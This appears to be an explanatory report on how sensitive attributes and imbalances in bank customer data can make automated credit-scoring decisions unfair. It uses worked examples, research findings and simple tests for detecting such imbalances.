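# Gender and Other Sensitive Attributes in Bank Data as a Source of Unfair Automated Decisions

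## How lenders automate decisions and what a sensitive attribute is

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide who gets credit, how much and at what price. Before scoring began in the middle of the twentieth century, credit managers relied on their own judgment. Many of them assumed that women could not manage money or would earn less once they had children, so a woman typically needed a man to co-sign. Lenders introduced scoring partly to get rid of such prejudices, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). But lenders derive scoring formulas from the records of past customers. If those records contain few women, or describe women and men differently, a formula can produce unfair decisions even if it does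 not include gender.

It is hard to say how many lenders now automate their decisions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use artificial intelligence (AI), but that figure covers everything from fraud detection to summarising documents. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten made up about 67% of the large banks that reported live AI credit scoring to the ECB, which implies a total of only about fifteen. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI's impact on banking* that it is unclear whether logistic regression, the traditional scoring method, counts as AI under EU law, so the count may well miss older automated systems. They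 also warn against generalising from so small a sample. The banks in the sample often automated small retail loans and otherwise used models to support a human decision. Some took human involvement to mean only explaining the decision to a customer who asked.

### From application form to decision

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, followed the standard procedure on 79,386 car loans that a large European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. The bank recorded each customer's gender, income, time in employment, marital status, number of children and occupation, and which phone numbers the customer gave. It also recorded the car's price, age and engine size, the down payment and the length of the loan. Many lenders also use a credit report. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default*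 (2025) compared six kinds of model, and the most useful variables included delinquent credit lines, recent credit inquiries and the ratio of debt to income.

Each old loan also has an outcome. This bank counted a customer as a defaulter after two consecutive missed monthly payments, and 1.7% of customers defaulted by this definition. Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted their models on 80% of the loans and tested the predictions on the other 20%. Lenders normally have outcomes only for the applicants they approved, which is known as the selective labels problem. A model built on past borrowers will therefore later score people unlike any in its data.

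Logistic regression turns the recorded variables into a probability of default, the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will not repay as agreed. Writing p for that probability, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default. Each x describes the applicant, for example 1 for single and 0 otherwise, and each β is a weight that the lender estimates from past loans. Lenders usually cut variables such as income into bands first, so that every band gets its own weight. One of Andreeva and Matuszyk's models included gender. Take a single man who wants more than five years to repay, offers a small down payment and has held his job for a few years, and whose other answers all fall in the model's baseline categories, which add nothing. Their weights give him this score:

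| Part of the application | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −7.394 |
| Single (baseline: married) | +1.493 |
| Loan over 60 months (baseline: up to 36) | +1.645 |
| Down payment up to 25% (baseline: 35–50%) | +1.270 |
| One to four years in the job (baseline: over seven) | +1.192 |
| Total | −1.794 |

Solving for p gives 1 / (1 + e^1.794), or 14.3%. A man with the baseline answer to every question would get 0.06%.

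In a logistic model, each answer adds the same amount whatever the other answers are, unless the lender deliberately builds in combinations. Tree-based models allow one variable's effect to depend on another's. A decision tree sorts past borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the income below some amount? has the applicant missed a payment?), where later questions can depend on earlier answers, and predicts each final group's default rate from the borrowers in it. For instance, a heavily used credit card may matter more for someone with a poor payment history. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines interactions of this kind. Single trees are unstable, so lenders combine many. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. Tree-based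 methods were the main type of AI for credit scoring among the ECB's 13 banks.

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare such models. With 1.7% of car loans going bad, a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 98.3% of the time and of no use to the bank. The common measure is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random defaulter ranks as riskier than a random repayer:

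AUC = P(p of a random defaulter > p of a random repayer), with ties counting one half

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking. Andreeva and Matuszyk's model reached 0.890 on loans held back for testing. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that lenders typically want a Gini of at least 40% (an AUC of 0.70) and that strong models exceed 60% (an AUC of 0.80). Trees can improve the ranking noticeably. On a widely used set of Taiwanese credit data, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.719 for logistic regression alone and 0.776 with a boosted correction. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every applicant's predicted probability of default would leave it unchanged.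 A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that the model's errors fall evenly on women and men.

The lender turns a probability into a decision by setting a cut-off, the probability of default above which it refuses an application. At a cut-off of 12%, the man in the example gets no loan. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that the cut-off can reflect the lender's appetite for risk, the design of the product, market conditions or a supervisor's requirements. Because no statistical procedure determines the cut-off, two banks with identical models can set different ones and approve different people.

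The estimated risk also affects the interest rate and credit limit offered to approved applicants. Suppose, for simplicity, that a lender pays 3% for its own funds and recovers nothing from defaulters. It breaks even at the interest rate r for which (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.03, where p is the borrower's probability of default. That rate is 5.1% for a borrower with a 2% probability of default and 14.4% for one with a 10% probability. Credit limits depend on similar considerations. When the New York regulator asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions on the Apple Card, a credit card it issued with Apple, the bank cited credit scores, income, existing debt, missed payments and the share of available credit already in use.

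### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Lawyers usually call these protected attributes or characteristics, and the list varies by country. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024) lists the nine covered by Britain's Equality Act: sex, race, age, sexual orientation, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds the receipt of public assistance and bars lenders from considering marital status. In the European car-loan model, being single rather than married multiplies the odds of default by more than four.

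A model that leaves out a sensitive attribute can still draw on information about it through a proxy, which is a permitted variable, or a combination of them, that carries that information. Some proxies are obvious, such as Andreeva and Matuszyk's occupation variable, which sorts jobs into typically female, typically male and neutral. Others are harder to spot. The default models in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) met every formal fairness condition tested, yet a low level of education pushed men towards a prediction of default more strongly than it pushed women. The paper treats this as gender information leaking into the predictions, which is plausible, but such a gap can also arise because the men and women in a dataset differ in other respects. The gap is therefore better evidence that a proxy may exist than of how strong it is.

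An aware model receives the sensitive attribute as an input, and a blind model does not. In the aware model of the car loans, being a woman lowers the log-odds of default by 0.457. A single woman whose form otherwise matches the man's therefore gets a probability of default of 9.5%, compared with his 14.3%. At a cut-off of 12%, the bank lends to her and refuses him. Andreeva and Matuszyk also fitted a blind model to the same loans. It gives both applicants 12.7%, so the bank refuses both. It isn't obvious which model is fair. The aware model treats two people with the same finances differently because of their gender, while the blind one gives the woman a higher estimate because men with similar details default more often in these loans.

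### Kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination is the legal term for treating someone worse because of a sensitive attribute; US law calls it disparate treatment. In an unusually clear Finnish case from July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company did not look into his income. An outside scoring service had scored him by how common poor credit records were among people of his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women because men default more often. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal ordered the company to stop the practice, under threat of a €100,000 fine. *Algorithms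 in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, records the finding as direct multiple discrimination.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, arises when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, many lenders give better terms to people with long and varied credit histories. Where couples tend to put the mortgage and the cards in the husband's name, wives will have thinner histories and get worse terms. Whether that is unlawful depends on the lender's justification and on the jurisdiction. US federal rules dropped the disparate-impact test for credit in July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The distinction between indirect and direct discrimination is also unclear. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse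 and Pence, 2020) explains that US regulators may treat a very close proxy, such as a set of postcodes chosen to pick out minority neighbourhoods, as the attribute itself.

Economists ask instead why the decision-maker discriminates. One possible reason is prejudice, which they call taste-based discrimination, where the lender dislikes dealing with a group and will give up profit to avoid it. *Bad Taste* (Montoya, Parrado and colleagues, 2026) tested for this among loan officers at Chilean banks. The design, which Montoya and colleagues described in a 2020 draft, used 404 real people, with the men and women matched on income, employment and credit history. Each person emailed four randomly assigned loan requests to four different officers. Women's approval rate was 18% lower than men's, and most of the gap came from officers whom an earlier survey had identified as favouring men. The researchers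 also told some officers that, according to official statistics, women repay better. Biased officers revised their beliefs but discriminated as much as before, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake about risk.

In statistical discrimination, a lender uses group membership as a signal of something it can't observe, such as an applicant's intention to repay. It can do this without any hostility toward the group. Svea Ekonomi's score worked this way, and the company defended it on economic grounds, according to the Finnish ombudsman's statement on Equinet's website. The Finnish case was therefore direct discrimination with a statistical motive. Prejudice costs a lender money, but statistical discrimination can be profitable, so competition gives lenders little reason to abandon it. Taking the decision away from loan officers should reduce discrimination from prejudice, but it may leave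 statistical discrimination unchanged or even extend it.

A lender that relies on a probability of default cannot judge an applicant purely as an individual, because that probability is an average over other people who resemble the applicant, and nobody can estimate it from a single case. The Finnish authorities accepted automated scoring but objected to letting group statistics outweigh the facts about the applicant himself.

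### When a disparity is unfair

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, and it is unfair only if it lacks a justification. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, who work for Britain's financial regulator, define bias as unjustified differences in predictions or decisions, and they stress that a gap in outcomes does not by itself show unfair treatment.

The Apple Card case depended on this distinction. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York regulator analysed nearly 400,000 applications from the state and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. One might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had a single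 card. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the bank for explaining its decisions badly.

Equal approval rates can hide unequal loan terms. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2023) showed 334 Turkish loan officers real applications from small businesses and randomly varied the applicant's gender. The officers approved men and women at the same rate, but were 26% more likely to ask for a guarantor when the applicant was a woman.

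The argument over any particular gap is therefore about which justifications hold. Lenders usually cite creditworthiness, saying that the groups got different terms because they posed different risks. The regulator accepted this in the Apple Card case, but it was not enough in Finland, even though men there did default more often. Creditworthiness is also judged from records that reflect past practices. A wife whose name never went on the mortgage has less evidence of reliability to show a lender, however reliably the couple paid.

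## How an imbalance in customer data leads to unfair decisions

When people call a credit dataset imbalanced, they may mean any of four things. A group-size imbalance means the dataset holds many more people from one group than from another. A default-rate difference means the groups fail to repay at different rates. The quality of information can also differ between groups, as when a typical man has ten past loans on record and a typical woman has one. Finally, defaults are usually scarce compared with repayments, whatever the borrower's gender, which engineers call class imbalance. Andreeva and Matuszyk's car loan data, for example, included only about 1,350 defaulters.

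Any of these can occur without the others. A bank with equal numbers of female and male customers may still have less data about the women, and a bank with few female customers may find that they repay exactly as men do.

When a lender's customers are divided into four groups by gender and whether they defaulted, women who defaulted are often the smallest group. Most customers repay, many lenders have fewer female customers than male ones, and women often repay better. Caire and Fernandez Vidal (2024), in *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring*, a guide for lenders in developing countries, report that they have worked with more than a hundred lenders and found very few where men had the better record of paying on time. This is professional experience and not a survey, but it shows how the group can be small even where most customers are women. In their illustrative portfolio, three of the 60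 loans to women and four of the 40 loans to men go bad, so a model has only three examples from which to learn what distinguishes women who default.

### How the majority shapes the fit

A training algorithm chooses the model that minimises the average loss, where loss measures how far each prediction was from what the borrower actually did. That average can be split by gender:

average loss = (share of men × men's average loss) + (share of women × women's average loss)

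With 750 men and 250 women in the data, reducing the men's average loss lowers the total three times as much as an equal reduction in the women's. This does no harm if one rule suits everybody, but if the best rules for men and women differ, the algorithm produces a compromise closer to the men's. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this problem in services such as speech recognition, which may work badly for non-native speakers. They also pointed out that badly served users tend to leave, which makes the minority even smaller in the next round of data.

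In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 past customers and knows each one's repayment record. It uses a blind model whose only input is whether a customer has been in the same job for a long or a short time. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 9%.

| Customers | Number | Defaults | Actual default rate | Model's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
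| Men, long tenure | 500 | 20 | 4% | 4% | Approve |
| Men, short tenure | 250 | 30 | 12% | 9.75% | Refuse |
| Women, long tenure | 100 | 4 | 4% | 4% | Approve |
| Women, short tenure | 150 | 9 | 6% | 9.75% | Refuse |

The model can't distinguish the men with short tenure from the women, so the estimate that minimises its loss is their combined default rate, 39 out of 400, or 9.75%. This is above the cut-off, so the bank refuses 150 of the 250 women (60%) and 250 of the 750 men (33%). Yet women default less often overall, at 5.2% against 6.7% for men. The women with short tenure have a default rate of 6%, comfortably below the cut-off, but the bank refuses them because most people with short tenure are men, and the men in this group default more often, which raises the combined estimate.

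Short job tenure, for example, might mean a career break for many of the women and a lost job for many of the men. Caire and Fernandez Vidal give the example of property. In many countries women are less likely than men to have land, a house or a car in their own name, but may have access to such assets through their family. Owning nothing on paper is therefore less informative about a woman's ability to repay than about a man's, and a scorecard that treats the two alike will underrate the woman.

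The small number of women does not by itself explain the bank's refusals. If short tenure meant a 12% default rate for both sexes, the model would estimate 12% for everyone with short tenure, whether the bank had 250 female customers or 25. It would still refuse 60% of women and 33% of men, and someone might still object to that, but the estimates would be right. Women's overall default rate would be 8.8%, higher than the men's.

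Suppose instead that the default rates were the original ones but the bank had 750 women, with tenure in the same proportions as before. Its 700 customers with short tenure would have a default rate of 8.1%, and the bank would approve them all. The mix of women and men therefore matters when short tenure carries a different risk for each group, which is why rebalancing the data can change decisions. But the model still wouldn't be accurate, because the bank would be lending to 250 men with a 12% default rate, whom it would refuse if it knew their risk.

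A group-size imbalance thus does harm only when the groups also differ in some other way. The one exception is noise. Women and men with long tenure have the same 4% default rate, but the women's rate is based on four defaults and the men's on twenty. Two more defaults would raise the women's rate to 6%, but the men's only to 4.4%. If the bank used a separate model for each sex, an unlucky year could change the women's estimates considerably. This problem shrinks with more data. With a hundred times as many customers in the same proportions, the typical error from chance would fall to a tenth, while the blind model would still estimate a 9.75% default risk for women with short tenure.

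### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

The invented bank knew how all of its customers had repaid. Once it applies the 9% cut-off, it will only learn how customers with long tenure repay. This is the problem of selective labels again, which also affects bail decisions, as *The Selective Labels Problem* points out. The credit industry calls training on approved applicants alone the "known good-bad" approach, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that a model built this way predicts less well when the lender applies it to all applicants.

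For the women in the example, the mistake doesn't correct itself. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are just like the first. The bank lends to the 600 with long tenure and sees 4% of the women and 4% of the men default, as the model predicted. The bank can't learn from these new records that the refused women would have defaulted at 6%.

Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The estimates usually come from a model trained on approved applicants, so they can carry over its errors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the error in a group's estimated overall default rate equals the share of the group that the lender refused, multiplied by the average error in the estimates for those applicants.

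Their formula shows that if the invented bank fills in the missing outcomes with its old estimate of 9.75%, the completed dataset will show women as the riskier sex, when they are in fact the safer one. The estimate is 3.75 percentage points too high for the refused women, and the bank refused 60% of women, so women's overall default rate comes out 2.25 points too high, at 7.45%. For the refused men the estimate is 2.25 points too low, and the bank refused a third of men, so men's overall rate comes out 0.75 points too low, at 5.9%.

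Selective labels can also make a fairness test misleading. Equal opportunity requires that women and men who would repay have the same chance of approval. But a lender observes repayment only for people it approved. If it tests equal opportunity on them alone, the approval rate is 100% for both groups, so the measured gap is zero no matter whom the lender refused, as Valdrighi and colleagues prove. They show that two other fairness measures that depend on repayment can also look perfect among approved applicants while failing in the whole population. Statistical parity does not have this problem because it compares approval rates, which a lender knows without waiting to see who repays.

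### What past decisions by loan officers leave behind

Much of the data that lenders use to train models records decisions made by people, either in the past or at banks that still use models only as support. If those people treated women worse, the records will contain fewer women, and those women will have met a stricter standard than the men.

The Chilean loan-request experiment by Montoya and colleagues is good evidence that some loan officers treat women worse. According to the 2020 draft, the researchers assigned 1,616 requests to 629 officers at nine banks, for loans of $1,500 to $13,500 over 12 to 60 months. Participants copied out a standard text, attached their payslips and were not allowed to negotiate, so differences in bargaining could not explain the results. Officers approved 31% of the requests they received, and the approval rate was 6.4 percentage points lower for women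 (the 18% gap already mentioned). Among officers whose survey answers favoured men, women's approval rate was 54% lower than men's. The other officers favoured neither sex.

Participants never sent about a fifth of the requests, so the researchers recalculated the gap under extreme assumptions about the missing ones. It stayed between 5.7 and 7.9 points. A more serious limitation is that the participants were mostly young professionals approaching banks where they had no account, and officers may behave differently towards customers they know.

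The same draft also examined the Chilean regulator's records of real applications for instalment loans from 2013 to 2016, about 40% of which came from women. After controlling for income, debt history, credit score and many other factors, the researchers found practically no difference in approval rates between women and men. This seems inconsistent with the experiment. The records don't show how banks matched applicants to officers or everything an officer knew, and women who expect difficulty may apply only when their case is strong. A bank cannot conclude from equal approval rates in its files that its officers treated women and men equally.

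Unfair treatment may be easier to see in loan prices and amounts than in approvals. *Discriminacion de genero en el mercado de creditos de consumo* (Montoya and Undurraga, 2020) reports that women in Chile made 43% of consumer loan applications in 2018, asked for half as much as men on average, and paid interest rates 15% higher. They paid these higher rates even though Chilean women repay better than men. However, these are raw averages, and small loans may carry higher interest rates for everyone.

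Whether a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced officers copies their prejudice depends on what it learns to predict, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows. For example, a group of women might submit identical application forms. Half of them have something in their favour that a loan officer would notice but not write down, such as a clear account of how they will use the money. These women default at 2% and the others at 10%. A fair officer approves all of them, and the recorded default rate is 6%. A prejudiced officer holds women to a higher standard and approves only the lower-risk half, so the recorded rate is 2%. A model trained on those repayments will estimate a 2% default rate for every woman with this form. The officer's prejudice has made the model's estimates too favourable to women, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

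The result reverses if the lender trains the model to predict the officer's decision instead of the borrower's repayment. The model then learns to refuse the women the officer refused. The same happens if the lender counts refused applicants as if they had defaulted. A bank that wants to automate its officers' judgment, perhaps because it has too few defaults to learn from, therefore runs a much greater risk of reproducing their prejudice.

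Bias reversal shouldn't reassure lenders very much. It requires officers to act on information missing from the records, and it is certain only when the model's inputs include the applicant's gender or variables that reveal it. Without those inputs, the effect can go in either direction. The argument also ignores sampling noise, even though a prejudiced officer approves fewer women and so leaves less data on them for training. Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theory with simulations on police searches in New York, and it would be useful to see how often it holds for loans.

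Female borrowers repay better than male borrowers, which is a reason to investigate banks' decisions but is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Caire and Fernandez Vidal conclude that women face a stricter test, arguing that if lenders assessed women and men equally well, the women and men they approved would be equally risky. But approved women can be less risky even when both sexes face the same cut-off. Suppose a bank estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone below 10%. If most of the women it approves have a 2% risk and most of the men have an 8% risk, the women will repay better. Detecting a stricter test would require comparing women and men who only just got a loan.

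### Automatic approval in Peru

If loan officers cause a gender gap in lending, taking the decision away from them should close it. A large Peruvian bank came close to testing this in 2012 and 2013, when it tried out a new scoring tool for small businesses. Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, analysed the 1,883 applications, about half of them from women. The tool scored applicants on personality, intelligence and integrity, based on questions they answered on a tablet. Applicants who reached a set score automatically got a loan offer, with the amount tied to their score. For the rest, a loan officer visited the business, looked at the applicant's ordinary credit score and decided whether to lend, with more freedom over the amount.

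People who score just below a threshold are much like people who score just above it, so if the gap between women and men changes abruptly at that point, the likely cause is the change in how the bank decides. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Arraiz and colleagues checked that differences between women and men in recorded characteristics, such as sales and age, did not vary significantly between the two sides of the threshold.

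| | Below the threshold (officer decides) | Above the threshold (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a loan | About 80% of both women and men | Practically everyone |
| Took out a new loan within six months | 48% of men; women 18 points lower | No significant gap |
| Size of new loans | Women's significantly smaller | No significant gap |

Just below the threshold, officers made offers to women and men equally often, but women were much less likely to get a loan. Arraiz and colleagues think that the officers offered women smaller sums and that many women declined. This is plausible, but they had no record of the amounts that people turned down. They also counted loans from any lender, because some applicants used the bank's offer to borrow elsewhere.

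Below the threshold, women's loans were an estimated 45% or so smaller than men's. The study reports 61% because it reads a logarithmic estimate of −0.606 directly as a percentage. Above the threshold, the estimated gap was about 19%, small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that the gap disappears is therefore clearer for taking out a loan than for loan size. Even the clearer result is based on only 279 applicants, and the change at the threshold is barely distinguishable from chance.

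Risk does not seem to justify the officers' behaviour. Two years later, on both sides of the threshold, women were less likely than men to have overdue debts, and the researchers found no sign that automatic approval led to more defaults. Inexperience may partly explain the officers' behaviour, since the bank was new to small-business lending. The researchers found no gap in new borrowing between the same women and men in the months before the trial, when they could get loans only in the ordinary way.

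The tool's developers built the version used in Peru from 920 tests in Africa, not from the bank's past decisions. They compared people who had repaid loans with people who had not, and owners of more profitable businesses with owners of less profitable ones. Arraiz and colleagues suggest that the tool may have treated women and men alike because it had not learned from the bank's decisions. The trial suggests that removing discretion can make lending fairer, but a model trained on the bank's own files could have been less fair.

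### Thin files and noisy scores

A credit file is thin if it contains few loans or only a short history. Thin files result partly from earlier refusals, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. The best evidence on how thin files affect credit scores concerns race and income in the United States. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit reports of 50 million people to test how well a common American score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default among mortgage applicants. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income.

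Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, a problem known as selective labels. To work around it, Blattner and Nelson used the other loans that over 90% of applicants had on file. They checked whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Among approved applicants, trouble repaying these loans correlated strongly with trouble repaying the mortgage.

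The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks defaulters above repayers, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for richer ones. In this sense, the score is noisier for the disadvantaged groups. This noise does harm even if the score isn't too harsh on average. A sensible lender gives an unreliable score less weight and relies more on what it knows about applicants in general. Suppose the average applicant has a risk of 10, a particular applicant's score indicates a risk of 2, and the lender refuses anyone above 5. If the lender gives the score 80% of the weight, it estimates a risk of 3.6 and approves the loan. If the score deserves only 40%, the estimate is 6.8 and the lender refuses. The safe applicant is refused because the lender can't tell from the file that they are safe. The same noise helps some risky applicants, who also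 look closer to average than they should.

Blattner and Nelson then looked for the cause by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities, with up to 219 variables from the credit reports. Giving both groups equal weight, which should help if the majority dominates the fit, made no real difference. Neither did training a separate model for each group, which should help if one formula can't suit both. This was true for both logistic regression and tree-based models. The separate models relied on much the same variables in much the same way, so these data had no strong equivalent of the job-tenure example. Noise from small numbers wasn't much of a problem either, because the sample was so large.

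Differences in applicants' credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes future behaviour harder to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some lenders might not report first defaults, but adding data on payday loans did not narrow the gap. The behaviour of people with unstable incomes may be harder to predict.

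How much improved models could help is still debatable. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better. This suggests that lenders shouldn't treat the accuracy of an existing score as the best the data allow. The finding doesn't contradict Blattner and Nelson outright, since a new model can improve predictions for people with thin files and still predict better for people with thick ones.

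Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of mortgage lending to estimate the effects of the noise. American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, and Blattner and Nelson used this pattern to learn how people on the borderline of approval repay. They estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. In their simulation, the gaps in approval rates would shrink by up to half if the scores were equally precise for everyone. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed errors.

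These numbers don't necessarily apply to women, because whether women have thinner files depends on the place and the kind of borrower. Some of the Apple Card complaints suggested that wives may have thinner files, but among the Peruvian business owners close to the threshold, about a fifth of both women and men had a thin file.

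## Finding sensitive attributes and imbalances in a bank's data

Some banks have few female customers, some have little credit history for the women they serve, and some have neither problem. A bank therefore needs to examine its own records before training a model on them. Much of this work requires only simple tables. Caire and Fernandez Vidal start from a list of past applications that gives each applicant's gender, the lender's decision and, for approved loans, whether the borrower repaid. They think any lender with basic data skills can do this, even one that doesn't use scoring.

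### Which columns carry sensitive information

The analyst begins by listing every column that contains a sensitive attribute. Gender and date of birth are easy to spot. A title column can contain two attributes, since Mrs and Miss give both gender and marital status. Other columns reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly. A first name usually reveals gender, and a maternity payment in current account transactions may do so too.

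The German Credit dataset is useful for practice. It describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and it has been publicly available since 1994. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 articles on fairness in machine learning and found that German Credit was the third most popular dataset, used in 35 of them. The borrower's age has its own column, and so does whether the borrower was a foreign worker. Gender and marital status share a column. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, another column records whether the borrower had a telephone line in their own name. In many households of the 1970s the line may have been in the husband's name, so this column could carry some information about gender.

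### Counting people and comparing outcomes

The next step is to compare each group's share of the bank's borrowers with its share of applicants and of the local population. Suppose women make up half of the adults in a bank's area but only 30% of its borrowers. If they also make up 30% of applicants, the shortage arose before anyone applied, perhaps because of where the bank advertises or because women expected a refusal. If they make up half of applicants, the shortage comes from the bank's decisions or from women turning down its offers, as may have happened in Peru.

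The analyst then makes a cross-tabulation, a table that sets group membership against an outcome such as approval or default. Caire and Fernandez Vidal give this illustrative summary:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Approval rate | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Share of loans issued | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Loans that went bad | 5% | 10% | 7% |

Women in this example apply more often than men, have a slightly higher approval rate and repay better. Caire and Fernandez Vidal conclude that the lender may be able to lend more to women without taking on more risk. They acknowledge that the table doesn't show what causes the gaps, and that the lender would have to study its lending process, its culture and the social norms around it to find out. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the approval rates would give women 57% of the approved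 applications, but women hold 60% of the loans. In real data, this mismatch might mean that more men than women turned down the lender's offers.

Lenders can make the same comparison for loan amounts, collateral, guarantees and the accuracy of past default estimates. A bank that looked only at approvals would miss the extra demands for guarantors that Brock and De Haas found in Turkey.

Missing values need a separate table. If income is blank for 20% of women and 5% of men, a model that treats a blank as a sign of risk will penalise women more often than men. Deleting the incomplete records would reduce the proportion of women in the data. Missing values may also be recorded as an ordinary category. German Credit has no empty cells, but as Fabris and colleagues point out, one category in the property column covers both people who owned nothing and people whose property was unknown.

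### Measuring an association with Cramér's V

A difference between groups in a table can arise by chance, and a real difference can be too small to matter much. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) followed the usual reading of the German Credit data and counted 310 women and 690 men. They found that 109 women (35.2%) and 191 men (27.7%) were bad risks, a label that covers everything from late payment to default.

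The calculation compares these counts with what one would expect if gender made no difference. Since 30% of all the borrowers were bad risks, the expected number is 93 among the women and 207 among the men. Expected numbers are in brackets:

| | Bad risks | Good risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women" | 109 (93) | 201 (217) | 310 |
| "Men" | 191 (207) | 499 (483) | 690 |

Every count differs from its expected value by 16. The chi-squared statistic, written χ², squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

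χ² = 16²/93 + 16²/217 + 16²/207 + 16²/483 ≈ 5.7

Cramér's V adjusts this for the number of people and the size of the table:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of borrowers and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With n = 1,000 and k = 2, V is √0.0057, or about 0.08. If gender and repayment were unrelated, chance would produce a χ² this large less than 2% of the time. The association is therefore probably real, but it is weak.

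In Caire and Fernandez Vidal's example, V is slightly higher, at about 0.10. But their portfolio has only 100 loans, seven of them bad, and χ² is 0.9. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 1,000 loans in the same proportions, V would still be about 0.10, but chance would very rarely produce such a gap. An analyst should therefore report both the strength of an association and the evidence that it exists.

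The association between age and repayment in the German data is stronger. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, divided the borrowers at age 25. Of the 190 younger borrowers, 80 were bad risks, compared with 220 of the 810 older ones, which gives a V of about 0.13. However, they chose 25 because younger borrowers had a noticeably worse record, and choosing a dividing line this way tends to exaggerate the association.

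V can be low even when a column reveals some customers' gender. Suppose half of a bank's 1,000 customers are women and ten of those women receive maternity pay. The maternity pay column identifies those ten as women, but its V with gender is only 0.10 because it barely helps predict the gender of the other 990 customers.

V also depends on how the sample was collected. German Credit's compilers deliberately included far more bad loans than the bank really had, so that these made up 30% of the data. If the true share had been, say, 5%, the data would imply default rates of 6.2% for the "women" and 4.5% for the "men", and V would fall to about 0.04. The odds of default for the "women" would still be 1.42 times those for the "men", so the odds ratio is the safer measure for a sample like this.

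### The coding error in German Credit

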